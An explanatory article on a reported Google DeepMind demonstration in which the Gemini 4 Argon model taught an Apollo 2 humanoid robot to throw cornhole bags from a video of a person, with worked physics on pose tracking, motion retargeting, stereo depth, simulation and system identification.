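# The Gemini 4 Argon cornhole demonstration: how a humanoid robot learned to throw from a video of a person

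## What did Google DeepMind show in October 2026?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, made public an experiment in which a humanoid robot played cornhole, a game of throwing bean bags at a sloping board with a hole in it. The robot, Apollo, from the American company Apptronik, put seven bags in a row through the hole. Gemini 4 Argon (Argon for short), a general-purpose AI model used mainly to write software and handle office tasks, taught Apollo to throw, starting from a video of a person playing the game.

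Two press reports describe the steps in between. Antipov (2026) wrote *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку* for the Russian security news site SecurityLab on 19 October, and 何 (2026) followed from Taipei a week later with *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*. By their combined account, Argon tracked the swing of the person's arm in the video and mapped it onto Apollo's joints and hand. It measured the position of the board through the cameras in the robot's eyes. It then wrote a physics simulation, a program that computes how bodies move under forces, with the robot and the board in it, and practised there until the arm swung through a smooth arc. On the real robot, Argon observed the result of each throw and shifted the release point (where in the swing the hand lets go) by a few centimetres, and the run of seven followed.

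Antipov's report puts the announcement no later than 19 October. Neither reporter dates the throws themselves, which Google may have filmed some time before.

### The game

Cornhole is an American lawn game. Under the usual rules, the board measures 4 feet by 2 (122 by 61 cm) and slopes up at about ten degrees, from roughly 9 cm off the ground at the front edge, nearest the thrower, to 30 cm at the back. The hole is 6 inches (15 cm) across, and its centre is 9 inches from the top edge. The bag is a 6-inch square of cloth that weighs about 450 g. Bags used to contain dried corn but now often contain plastic pellets. In a match, two boards face each other with 27 feet (8.2 m) between their front edges, and players stand beside one board and throw underhand at the other. A bag through the hole scores three points, and a bag that stays on the board scores one. Only the difference between the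 two sides' points counts in each round, and the first side to reach 21 wins.

A bag can land on the board and slide up into the hole, or it can drop straight through without touching the board first, which players call an airmail. The slide is forgiving, because nearly a metre of board lies in front of the hole to catch a short throw. An airmail leaves much less room. From the regulation distance the hole is about 9.2 m away. Suppose the bag leaves the hand at 45 degrees, a metre above the ground, and ignore the air. If *d* is the horizontal distance to the hole, *h* the drop from hand to hole (here about three quarters of a metre) and *g* the acceleration of gravity, the speed *v* that the bag needs is given by

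*v*² = *g d*² / (*d* + *h*)

which comes to about 9.1 metres per second, with the bag in the air for 1.4 seconds. A throw one per cent too fast then carries about 17 cm too far, more than the full width of the hole. At half the distance the same error costs about 8 cm, and the bag might still go in.

So the distance greatly affects how hard the task was, but neither Antipov nor 何 gives it. They also don't mention the size of the board or whether the seven bags were airmails or slides. The dimensions above are those of the ordinary game, and Google's set-up may have differed.

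### The robot

何 names the robot as Apollo 2, the current version, where Antipov writes only "Apollo". The more specific name fits Apptronik's press release of 30 June, *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026), which unveiled Apollo 2 and described it as a platform for collecting data that had already been in use for more than a year. Apollo 2 comes with either legs or a wheeled base. The robots do warehouse, factory and shop tasks, either steered remotely by people or on their own, and the recordings are used to train Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's family of models for robots. Google DeepMind is one of the sites where the data is collected, so its researchers already had humanoids on site. Neither press report specifies whether the robot that threw the bags had legs or wheels.

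A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, usually one joint with its own motor. An elbow that only bends has one. A human arm has seven, not counting the fingers: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one in the twist of the forearm and two at the wrist. A robot whose joints differ from a person's in number, placement or range cannot copy a person's cornhole swing joint by joint.

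The public description of Apollo 2 does not include its joint count. Apptronik's June release also gave no height, weight or camera specifications. The first Apollo, shown in 2023, was about 1.73 m tall and weighed about 73 kg, but Apollo 2 may differ. The only information about the cameras comes from 何, who mentioned that the robot measured the board through cameras in its eyes but did not give their number or type.

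Neither Antipov nor 何 names the hand that threw the bags. It may well have been the SharpaWave, which has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom. Google DeepMind showed Apollo 2 with that hand in the summer of 2026, in a different demonstration controlled by a different model. The hand could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). If the SharpaWave also threw the cornhole bags, its fingers had to let go of each soft bag at nearly the same moment, because the last one to open would drag the bag off line. A simple gripper would not have this complication.

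### The model

Press reports differ on when Argon appeared because Google introduced it twice. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* as "rolling out soon", and Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google was unveiling it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Antipov uses the later date for Argon's introduction.

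At first, only paying consumers could use the model. *Google’s Gemini Argon 4 Is Now Available Worldwide* (Wright, 2026) lists access through Google's programming interface, its coding platform Antigravity, and the Gemini app for subscribers to the two paid plans. The opening price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one), and both rates were due to double later. An outside developer could therefore use the same named model within days of the demonstration, but without an Apollo robot.

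In a one-line description on 30 September, Kavukcuoglu presents Argon as a model for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence, without mentioning robots. Rao (2026), an engineer at Google, discusses its use in robots in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, a post for developers published on the day of the general release. Rao calls Argon a "general-purpose physical reasoning model" and reports a score of 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and space in three-dimensional scenes, higher than any other leading model's. The score is evidence that Argon can interpret a scene, but weaker evidence about throwing. Antipov also cautions that a high score on such a test does not show that a robot will manage unfamiliar actions outside a prepared setting.

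Google also has models that directly control robots such as Apollo 2. On 30 July, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, which is trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Given an instruction to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the model controlled Apollo 2 as it walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and set it down. A newer version followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called it Google's most capable model of this type. Neither Antipov nor 何 mentions a Gemini Robotics model taking part in the cornhole test.

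Argon controls a robot less directly, by writing short commands that other software turns into motion. In one of Rao's examples, it has to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. Argon receives a picture from a camera on the robot's wrist, with a grid of coordinates drawn over it, and replies with commands for where to look, grasp and place. Rao classifies the example as "zero-shot control", which roughly means control without training examples of that particular task. The example doesn't show how far the cornhole throws relied on similar ready-made software, which matters a great deal for judging what Argon did on its own.

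The example from Rao that most resembles the cornhole test involves Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with twelve degrees of freedom in its legs and six in an arm on its back. Spot had to throw soda cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Argon first built a working copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Google DeepMind maintains. It practised balancing on three legs in the simulator while pressing the pedal with the fourth, and Spot then did the same with the real bin.

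A simulator of this kind tracks the position and speed of every part and updates them in small time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on each part (gravity, the motors, contact with the floor or another object), calculates the resulting accelerations, and uses them to update first the speeds and then the positions. A bag in free flight takes very little computation. If Δ*t* is the length of a step, the program subtracts *g*Δ*t* from the bag's upward speed, moves the bag by its speed times Δ*t*, and repeats. With MuJoCo's default step of two milliseconds, the 1.4-second flight from the regulation distance takes about 700 steps. The arm is harder to simulate because its joints pull on one another and its motors have limits, and the moment when cloth slips from the fingers is harder still. 何 reports that Argon's cornhole simulation contained the robot's body and the board. Neither report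 names the simulator, so MuJoCo is only a reasonable guess based on the Spot example.

### Who reported what

All of the information ultimately comes from Google, but it was published in several places. Google DeepMind's post gave the main result, the seven throws. Norman Di Palo, a robotics researcher there, added details in his own post. Press reports then supplied most of the description of the method. The table lists the main claims about the demonstration and who made each one.

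| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Seven bags in a row went into the hole | Google DeepMind's post; also Antipov (19 October) and 何 (26 October) |
| Apollo made a few real throws before the run of seven | Di Palo's post |
| The work included system identification, which means adjusting a simulation's unknown quantities until it behaves like the real machine | Di Palo's post |
| The robot chose its own gestures and gave a spoken account of the process | Di Palo's post |
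| One video was enough as a starting point | Antipov |
| Argon wrote the code of the simulation itself | Antipov |
| The robot's eye cameras supplied the position of the board | 何 |
| The corrections moved the release point by a few centimetres | 何 |
| The method takes hours where older practice took weeks | 何 |

Antipov and 何 were probably both working from Google's material. 何's Taipei report is in Chinese but prints the phrase "Video-to-Sim-to-Real" in English, and Rao uses the very similar "Real-to-Sim-to-Real" for the Spot example, so 何 very likely drew on an English text from Google. Antipov links to Google DeepMind's page on its Gemini models for the cornhole test and to Rao's post for Spot. Agreement between the two reporters therefore adds little support to Google's claims. Antipov states that all the published results come from Google's own demonstrations and internal tests, and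 that nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

何 also divides the process into four steps: watching the video and tracking the movement; measuring positions and building the simulation; practising in simulation and adjusting the robot's posture; and adjusting the release point on the real robot. 何 credits this list to Argon itself. Di Palo mentions a spoken account, so the list may be what the robot recited in the video, though no one has confirmed this. If so, the list deserves some caution, because a language model can produce a clear summary of its work that leaves out failed attempts or help from people. The four steps do fit Antipov's independent description of the sequence, from video to written simulation to practice, and a robotics engineer would normally work in the same order.

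The claim about hours and weeks is the least precise of the set. 何 writes that a robot can acquire a complex skill in a few hours, whereas building a simulation by hand traditionally took weeks. This compares two different jobs and describes the method in general, so it doesn't tell us how long the cornhole work took. A week earlier, Antipov had pointed out that Google had published no comparison of cost or speed with established methods. A model that writes its own simulation quite plausibly saves an engineer many days, but how many it saved in this case is unknown.

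Di Palo's and Antipov's accounts of the number of attempts are compatible. Di Palo mentions a few real throws before the streak, while Antipov writes that Google has not released full statistics on the attempts that came before it. Both can be right, because "a few" is not an exact count and leaves open whether Apollo made other runs on other days. How much the seven throws show depends on the missing figure.

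Antipov qualifies his headline claim that the robot learned a new trick from one video. The video was the starting material for this one task, but it did not replace Argon's earlier training or the software that already ran the robot.

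## How does a video of a person throwing become a movement the robot can make?

何 covers the tracking of the person's swing and its mapping onto Apollo in a single sentence. Roboticists normally treat these as two jobs. Pose estimation turns the video into a moving three-dimensional skeleton of the person. Retargeting then converts the skeleton's movement into joint movements that a differently built robot can perform. Neither 何 nor Antipov names the method Argon used for either job, so other groups' published work is the best guide to what it probably did.

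### Tracking the person

A pose estimator starts with single frames. In each one, a neural network locates a fixed list of body points, such as the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips, and outputs the pixel position of each. Simple trackers use fewer than twenty points. *DuoMo* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Meta, uses 595, spread over the whole surface of the body.

A pixel fixes only a direction. If a point lies a distance *X* to the side of the camera's axis and a distance *Z* in front of the lens, it appears in the picture at

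*u* = *f X* / *Z*

where *u* is the distance from the centre of the picture and *f* is the focal length of the lens. Doubling both *X* and *Z* leaves *u* unchanged. A child 1.2 m tall standing 4 m away therefore fills exactly as much of the picture as a 1.8 m adult at 6 m, and no amount of care in locating the joints will tell them apart.

Estimators get round this by learning what people usually look like, but this fails when the person is unusual. In *MetricPose*, Zhu, Modi and colleagues (2026) placed a small simulated figure 5 m from a camera and ran SAM 3D Body, a widely used estimator from Meta, on the picture. Its distance estimate was wrong by more than 4 m. Adding a depth sensor to their own version cut the error to about 7 cm. A cheaper method uses the floor. If the program is given the camera's height and which way is down, it can work out where the floor is, and only one body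 size will then put the feet on it. Across their tests, the floor method lowered the error in joint positions by 31%, compared with 55% for the depth sensor and 12% for a retrained model that had only the picture.

For cornhole, the overall scale may not have mattered much, because enlarging a whole skeleton doesn't change its joint angles or how fast they change. The robot also didn't need the person's distance from the target, because it measured the position of its own board with its cameras.

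The tilt of each limb is a harder problem. A forearm that leans out of the plane of the picture by an angle *θ* looks shorter by a factor of cos *θ*, which changes slowly when *θ* is near zero. An error of 5% in the forearm's apparent length corresponds to a tilt of 18 degrees, and the length alone doesn't show whether the arm leans towards the camera or away from it. These errors would have little effect on the measured path of the hand if the camera was at the thrower's side, where the whole swing would lie nearly in the plane of the picture, but most of the swing would come straight at a camera behind the board, facing the thrower. Neither press report gives the camera's position.

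The tracker then has to join the frames into one movement. If the camera moved, the tracker must first subtract that motion. Wang and colleagues use one model to estimate the body's movement relative to the camera, then convert the result to fixed coordinates using an estimate of the camera's path. A second model, which has learned how people move, corrects movements that look implausible. On two standard collections of test videos, this method reduced errors in the recovered movement by 16% and 30% compared with earlier methods.

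The tracked positions must be cleaned up because small errors in position become large errors in speed. If the tracker misplaces the wrist by a random 1 cm in every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, the speed calculated between two successive frames is typically wrong by about 0.4 m/s, or nearly 5% of the speed of a cornhole throw from the regulation distance. Averaging over neighbouring frames reduces this noise, but it also flattens curves. An arm turning at 14 radians (about 800 degrees) per second sweeps through 27 degrees between frames, and a plain average of three frames would place the hand of a 0.6 m arm about 4 cm inside its real arc. A learned model of human movement can do better than an average if it was trained on enough fast throws.

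In practice, the errors are larger than 1 cm, though not all of them vary randomly from frame to frame. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best single-frame methods misplace joints in everyday video by about 7 cm on average, even after the estimated hips are aligned with the true ones. That is accurate enough to recover the style of a swing, but far too coarse for getting a bag through a 15 cm hole several metres away.

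Argon may have found the joints itself by looking at the frames, or it may have written a short program that ran an existing pose estimator. A press report could fairly describe either as tracking. Writing such a program is an ordinary coding task, but finding the joints directly would require accurate measurement from a model trained mainly on text, code and images.

### The moment of release

The moment the bag leaves the hand is the most important in the throw and the hardest to see in a video. At 30 frames a second, a hand moving at 9 m/s travels 30 cm between frames, so the release almost certainly happens between two of them. The hand is also blurred in the frames on either side. If the shutter stays open for a sixtieth of a second, the blur is 15 cm long. The fingers also partly hide the bag until it is released.

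Baseball analysts have worked on the same problem for years. In *Mitigating Motion Blur for Robust 3D Baseball Player Pose Modeling*, Bright and Chen (2023) found that 30-frame-per-second broadcast video often blurs a pitcher's fast-moving limbs, which limits existing pose estimators. Adding artificial blur to the training images improved those estimators by 29% on average. A later system, *PitcherNet* (2024), estimates a pitch's release point and speed from broadcast footage. A cornhole bag moves at roughly a quarter of the speed of a professional pitch, so there is less blur.

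Another simple remedy is to film with a phone that records 240 frames a second, which shrinks the gap from 30 cm to just under 4 cm. Another is for a program to ignore the fingers, track the bag once it is clear of the hand, and trace its path back to where it meets the hand's path. Google has not said what kind of video it used.

Even if the person's release were measured perfectly, it would be wrong for the robot, because the robot's arms are a different length and its fingers open at a different speed.

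### Why the robot cannot copy the angles

Copying a person's joint angles to the robot's motors, the obvious way to transfer a swing, introduces errors. *Retargeting Matters*, a 2025 Stanford study by Araújo, Ze and colleagues, reports that the robots float above the floor, sink into it or slide their feet, and their hands drift away from where they should be. The angles also need converting first, because a human shoulder is a ball-and-socket joint that turns in every direction, while most humanoids imitate it with a chain of hinges.

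An even simpler objection to copying a person's joint angles in a throw is that a longer arm moves the hand faster. If a person's arm measures 0.6 m from the shoulder to the middle of the hand and swings at 14 radians per second, the hand's speed is the length times the rate of turning, or 8.4 m/s. A robot with a 0.7 m arm that copies the angles exactly, with the same timing, moves its hand at 9.8 m/s. On level ground, the range of a throw grows with the square of the speed, so the robot throws about 36% further. The gain is slightly smaller with the 0.75 m drop from hand to hole assumed earlier. The person's bag then flies 7.9 m and the robot's 10.5 m, so with a hole 9.2 m away, the person's throw is about 1.3 m short and the robot's about 1.3 m too long.

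The robot's arm is longer than the person's, so it can match the person's hand speed by turning at 12 radians per second instead of 14. It has to turn at 13 for the bag to reach the hole.

### Retargeting as an optimisation

Most retargeting programs match points in space instead of angles. They pick corresponding points on the two bodies (hands, elbows, feet, trunk) and search, for each frame, for the joint angles that bring the robot's points closest to the person's:

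minimise over *q*: Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ‖*p*ᵢ(*q*) − *x*ᵢ‖²

subject to *q*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *q* ≤ *q*ₘₐₓ, |*q̇*| ≤ *q̇*ₘₐₓ, |*τ*| ≤ *τ*ₘₐₓ, and *c* inside *S*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *q* is the list of all the robot's joint angles, together with the position and tilt of its trunk.
- *i* numbers the matched points, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all of them.
- *p*ᵢ(*q*) is the place where point *i* on the robot ends up when the joints have the angles *q*. The program computes it from the lengths of the robot's limbs.
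- *x*ᵢ is the target for that point, which is the person's matching point after scaling to the robot's size.
- ‖ ‖ stands for the straight-line distance between the two.
- *w*ᵢ is a weight. A large weight on the hand and a small one on the elbow mean that the elbow may go wherever it must, as long as the hand follows its path.
- *q*ₘᵢₙ and *q*ₘₐₓ are the ends of each joint's range.
- *q̇* is the speed of each joint and *q̇*ₘₐₓ the fastest its motor can turn.
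- *τ* is the torque, or turning force, that each motor has to supply, and *τ*ₘₐₓ the most it can.
- *c* is the centre of pressure, the point on the floor through which the ground in effect pushes the robot up, and *S* is the area enclosed by its feet or wheels. If *c* reaches the edge of *S*, the robot starts to tip.

The scaling deserves as much attention as the minimisation. Araújo and colleagues trace most of the faults in earlier programs to it. Their own method, General Motion Retargeting (GMR), computes each target as

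*x*ᵢ = (*H* / *H*₀) [*s*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *y*₀) + *s*₀ *y*₀]

Here *y*ᵢ is the position of the person's point, and *y*₀ is the position of the body's root, usually the pelvis. *H* is the person's height and *H*₀ is a reference height. The factor *s*ᵢ is chosen for each part of the body, and *s*₀ is the factor for the root. Separate factors allow for a robot with, for example, long arms and short legs.

GMR then solves the problem in two passes. The first matches the positions of the hands and feet and the directions the body parts point. The second starts from that result and also matches the positions of all the other parts. Each pass improves the angles in up to ten small steps, stopping early if the steps no longer help. GMR starts each new frame from the previous frame's solution, which usually keeps the movement continuous.

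GMR enforces only the limits on joint range. Speed, torque and balance depend on the robot's masses and on how the movement changes over time. Many groups handle these in a later stage, in which a simulated robot learns to follow the retargeted movement without falling. Argon's practice in simulation could have served the same purpose.

The robot's limits can change the look of a throw considerably. If its shoulder motor can turn at only 9 radians per second, a 0.7 m arm moves the hand at 6.3 m/s, well short of the 9.1 m/s that the regulation distance needs. An elbow that straightens at 7 radians per second, with 0.4 m from elbow to hand, adds the missing 2.8 m/s if the arm is fully extended at release. The robot would then flick its forearm, whereas the person kept a straight arm. Antipov similarly says of Google's approach that the robot does not have to copy the person mechanically, and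 that the system must choose movements that suit the robot's joints and motors. Apollo's actual limits are not public.

Matching points does not by itself solve the problem of the longer arm. If the program scales up the hand's path in proportion to the arm but keeps the video's timing, the hand travels one sixth farther in the same time and again reaches 9.8 m/s. The formula preserves the shape of the movement, which doesn't determine whether the bag goes in the hole. An engineer could add a term for the hand's velocity at release, slow the whole swing down, or adjust the speed during practice. 何 reports that Argon adjusted the posture and the swing in simulation, which suggests that the retargeted swing was only a starting point.

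### How much do retargeting errors matter?

Araújo and colleagues tested this directly. They took 21 recorded human movements, including walking, running, dancing and kung fu, which lasted from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes, and converted each for the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Each movement had four versions: one from GMR, one each from two older open programs called PHC and ProtoMotions, and one from a set published by Unitree, which has not released its method. They trained a separate controller on each version in the same way, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A trial counted as a success only if the simulated robot reached the end of the movement without its trunk straying too far from the reference.

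Fourteen of the 21 movements went well whichever program had prepared them. Results for the other seven depended on the program, and the failures had visible causes. In one dance, PHC had sunk the body as much as 60 cm into the floor. The controller trained on that version never finished the dance in 100 trials, while those trained on the other three versions each finished at least 99 times. In a stop-and-go run, ProtoMotions had passed one leg through the other, and success fell to 20%, compared with 98% for GMR. In another dance, sudden jumps in the waist angle cut GMR's success rate to 51% in a second simulator, where the other three versions scored 100%.

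These results are reassuring for an underhand throw, which is short and keeps the feet in place, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy. The study counted a movement as successful if the robot stayed upright and roughly on course. Body parts were still typically 2 to 3 cm from the reference, measured relative to the robot's trunk, and an error that size is acceptable in a dance but may be too large for a throw. The movements also came from a motion-capture studio, whose recordings are much cleaner than a skeleton recovered from one video, and the study left out movements that involve handling objects.

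A later paper, *Make Tracking Easy* (2026), retargeted a simple movement, raising and lowering the arm, with both GMR and its own trained network. GMR produced abnormal shoulder angles, while the network produced a smooth curve. Controllers trained on the network's smoother movements also lasted longer before failing. In a swing that takes a fraction of a second, a jump in the shoulder angle just before release would throw the bag off line.

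Which program is best remains unsettled, partly because most of these comparisons come from people presenting their own program. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) presents one that handles 12 humanoids. In tests on the G1 with 4,096 trials per movement, its tracking errors were comparable to or lower than those of GMR and ProtoMotions. *PHUMA* (2025) compared six ways of preparing the data and concluded that faithfulness to the original movement affects the controller more than any other quality. This finding probably carries over poorly to cornhole, because an unfaithful reference hurts a controller that has to imitate a person, and a throwing robot isn't judged on resemblance.

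### The hand

The fingers need separate treatment. It is simpler to give the robot a secure grip and set a single time for it to release the bag than to match fingertip positions frame by frame. Matching them would be of little use, because the bag hides much of the hand in the video and the only finger movement that matters is the one that releases the bag.

The robot has to grip the bag more firmly than its weight alone would require. At 13 radians per second on a 0.7 m arm, a 450 g bag pulls outward with a force of about 53 newtons, twelve times its weight. The hand then has to release the bag quickly, but no motor can open it instantly. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot built for fast movements, reports a delay of 39 to 67 milliseconds between the command to open the hand and the ball leaving it. The delay depended on the mass of the ball and on the position and motion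 of the arm. In the 28 milliseconds between the shortest and longest delays, an arm turning at 14 radians per second moves another 22 degrees. The robot in *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had to start opening its gripper about 240 milliseconds early, and changes to that timing strongly affected the distance of the throw.

Sending the command sooner easily cancels a constant delay, but variation from throw to throw is harder to correct. *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing* (2026) used a Kuka arm with the multi-fingered Allegro hand, measured the delay with a force sensor and corrected for it. The robot still missed some targets, mainly because the calculation was based on objects leaving the hand instantly, when they actually slide and pivot against the fingers. Variation in the release time made this worse. A soft cloth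 bag would presumably slide and drag more than a hard object.

The delay also depends on which hand Apollo used, and it may not have been the SharpaWave. Google DeepMind also ran Apollo 2 in July with a hand from another maker, Inspire, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

何 writes that Argon mapped the throw onto the robot's hand, which could refer to the grip, the angle of the palm, the timing of the fingers or all three. The timing is the least likely to have come from the video, because a hand at 9 m/s moves 3 cm in about 3 milliseconds, a tenth of the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. 何 reports that the corrections from the real throws were similarly small, at a few centimetres.

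## How does the robot locate the board and build a simulation to practise in?

The source does not explain how Argon used the cameras in Apollo's eyes to measure the board's position. If Apollo has two cameras side by side, the standard method is triangulation.

### Distance from two cameras

A second camera, a known distance to the side, supplies the depth that a single picture lacks. It fixes a second direction, and the point must lie where the two lines cross. Suppose both cameras face the same way, with their lenses a distance *B* apart. A point at depth *Z* and sideways position *X* appears at *f X* / *Z* in the left picture and at *f* (*X* − *B*) / *Z* in the right one. Subtracting removes *X* and leaves a difference *d* = *f B* / *Z*, which engineers call the disparity. Turned round, this gives the depth:

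*Z* = *f B* / *d*

The formula only works after the cameras are calibrated. An engineer photographs a printed checkerboard from many angles, and a program searches for the focal length, lens distortion and relative position of the two cameras that best fit the positions of the squares' corners in the photos.

Take a focal length of 800 pixels and a spacing of 10 cm as an example. A board 6 m away then has a disparity of only 13.3 pixels. If the program misjudges the disparity by a small amount δ*d*, the error in depth is approximately

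δ*Z* ≈ *Z*² δ*d* / (*f B*)

With two closely spaced cameras, an error of a quarter of a pixel makes a board 6 m away seem about 11 cm too near or too far. This distance error grows with the square of the distance, so it is under 3 cm at 3 m but 26 cm at 9.2 m, the distance to the hole in a regulation game. The same quarter-pixel error shifts the board's estimated position sideways by only 2 mm at 6 m. A robot that relied on such cameras would therefore aim in nearly the right direction but could easily throw too short or too long.

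Averaging many pictures of a still board reduces random errors but not calibration errors. A slight knock or a warm mounting can change the disparity by a quarter of a pixel, because this only requires one camera to turn by less than a fiftieth of a degree relative to the other.

A plain painted board also has few points to match. When the cameras are side by side, the front edge is useless because it runs parallel to the line between the lenses and every part of it looks the same. The side edges and the rim of the hole work better.

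### Using the board's known shape

The program can use the known size of a cornhole board to calculate its distance. If the board is *W* wide and fills *w* pixels, its distance is *f W* / *w*. The error formula is the same as before, but with the board's 61 cm width in place of the 10 cm between the robot's eyes, so the error at 6 m falls from 11 cm to just under 2 cm. In practice a program would adjust the position and tilt of a model board until all its edges line up with those in the picture. This also locates the hole better than looking at the hole alone, because from a standing robot's eye height at 6 m the hole is only about 20 pixels wide and 8 high.

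The method gives the wrong distance if the assumed size is wrong. A board that is really 60 cm wide would appear about 10 cm farther away than it is.

The camera's height above the floor, *H*, is another known length that can be used to measure distance. If the camera is level, a point on the floor at distance *Z* appears *f H* / *Z* pixels below the horizon. The table gives the distance error that a quarter-pixel mistake causes with each of these known lengths, using the same 800-pixel focal length.

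| Known length | Board at 3 m | Board at 6 m | Board at 9.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera spacing, 10 cm | 2.8 cm | 11 cm | 26 cm |
| Board width, 61 cm | 0.5 cm | 1.8 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Camera height, 1.6 m | 0.2 cm | 0.7 cm | 1.7 cm |

The last row makes the floor method look better than it is, because the method depends on the camera's tilt. A tilt error of a tenth of a degree shifts the board's estimated position by 4 cm at 6 m, and a humanoid's head nods and sways by more than a tenth of a degree unless the robot stands very still.

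Google has used the floor method, or something close to it, with Argon on another robot. In the mug-and-napkin example, Rao gives Argon a command named "deproject". It takes a point in the image from one calibrated camera and the height of a horizontal surface, and returns the corresponding position on that surface in the robot's coordinates. Argon could have used such a command to locate the foot of the cornhole board with only one camera.

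Argon's part would then have been to locate the board in the picture, and earlier Gemini models could already do much of this. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.0 could match points between pictures taken from different positions and draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Gemini AI Model Helps Robots Think in the Real World*, the later Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 could combine an overhead camera with one on the robot's wrist. Neither ability implies accuracy to a quarter of a pixel. Rao's example gives coordinates as fractions of the picture, to two decimal places. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, one step in the second decimal is about 13 pixels, which is as large as the entire disparity of a board 6 m away. That is accurate enough to pick up a mug a few centimetres from the gripper and its camera. To locate a cornhole board accurately, Argon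 more likely wrote or called an ordinary program that finds edges and corners.

### From the camera to the robot

The cameras measure positions relative to the head, but the arm needs them relative to the body. The program converts one to the other with

*p*(robot) = *R* *p*(camera) + *t*

where *R* is a rotation that allows for the direction the head is facing, and *t* is the offset from the body's origin to the camera. Both come from the angles of the neck and waist joints, so an error in those angles moves the board. Half a degree of error in the turn of the neck displaces it by 5 cm sideways at 6 m, far more than the 2 mm from the pixels.

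Engineers usually reduce this error by having the robot hold its hand, or a printed marker, in several places. A program calculates each position from the angles of the arm's joints and compares it with the position the cameras measure. It then adjusts *R* and *t* until the two sets of positions match as closely as possible.

An error that stays the same from throw to throw does limited harm, since every bag misses by roughly the same amount and a small change to the throw can cancel it. Argon shifted the release point by a few centimetres, which may have compensated for errors of this kind, among others.

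### What the simulation has to contain

何 mentions the robot's body and the board, but the simulation surely includes more, because a practice throw also needs a bag, a hand to release it and motors to move the arm.

The body is a set of rigid parts connected by joints. Each part has a mass, a centre of mass and a resistance to turning, and each joint has an axis and a range of motion. The manufacturer knows these values from the robot's design. Google DeepMind's public library of robot models for MuJoCo includes the first Apollo, so Argon may not have had to describe the newer robot's body from scratch.

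The simulated motors need the same torque and speed limits as the real ones, or Argon would learn a swing that the real arm could not perform.

The simplest way to simulate the hand is to leave out the fingers, fix the bag to the palm and detach it at a chosen moment. This kind of simulation cannot predict the exact release, because its release is perfectly clean, while a real hand has the same problems as the throwing robots in the last section.

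The programmer has to assemble the simulated board from separate pieces around the hole. Many physics programs, including MuJoCo, detect collisions faster by treating each solid as if a tight skin were stretched around it, which fills in any hollow. A board loaded as one solid would look right on the screen, but no bag would fall through the hole. Four rectangles are the quickest way to build the board, but they leave a square opening, which has 27% more area than a round hole of the same width. The simulated robot would then score with throws that would hit the rim of a real board. A ring of small wedges comes closer to a circle.

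The bag could be modelled as a single rigid block, which is good enough for its flight but less so for its landing, because a cloth bag full of pellets sags and spreads on impact. How far the bag slides after landing depends on the coefficient of friction, which is the friction force divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. A bag that is moving up the ten-degree slope at 3 m/s after it lands slides 98 cm if the coefficient is 0.3 and 81 cm if it is 0.4, a difference greater than the width of the hole.

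*EgoPhys* (2026) describes a way to build a simulated copy of a deformable object from one first-person video of someone playing with it. A real robot arm then used the copy to plan how to handle the object. Argon would hardly have needed that much detail, however, for a bag that drops straight through the hole.

In MuJoCo, all of this goes into a text file that lists the bodies, joints, motors and surfaces with their numerical values. A separate program loads the file, sends commands to the motors at each time step and records where the bag goes. Writing both is ordinary programming that a capable coding model can do quickly, but choosing the values is hard. Antipov describes Google's approach as giving a general-purpose model jobs that engineers used to do by hand, namely modelling objects, setting physical values and writing much of the control code.

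It is not public whether the cornhole simulation ran in MuJoCo. Rao says more generally that Argon can build "physically calibrated" simulations from a robot's camera feeds, video filmed by a person wearing the camera, or sketches on paper. Google and the chip maker NVIDIA also developed MuJoCo-Warp, a version of MuJoCo that Google Cloud's *Build safe, adaptive physical agents* describes as up to 100 times faster than the standard one. Cornhole would not have required that speed, because a three-second throw takes about 1,500 time steps and an ordinary computer can simulate a great many such throws in an hour.

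### System identification

Some of the values are impossible to see in a picture. No camera shows how late a motor responds or how much friction there is in a gearbox. Engineers find such quantities by making the real machine move, recording what it does, and adjusting the simulation until it moves the same way. In symbols, they

minimise over *φ*: Σₜ ‖*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ(*φ*)‖²

Here *φ* is the list of unknown quantities, *y*ₜ is the real robot's measured motion at time *t*, and *ŷ*ₜ(*φ*) is the simulated motion at that time if the unknowns have the values *φ*. Squaring the differences makes large errors count most and stops positive and negative errors from cancelling.

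If a shoulder motor responds 30 milliseconds late and the engineer commands a steady turn of 2 radians per second, the real joint trails the command by 0.06 radians. A simulation with no delay is therefore off by 0.06 radians at each moment, which adds 0.0036, the square of the error, to the sum. A simulated delay of 20 or 40 milliseconds adds only 0.0004, and a delay of 30 adds zero, so the program chooses 30. With real measurements, the sum still has a lowest point but never reaches zero.

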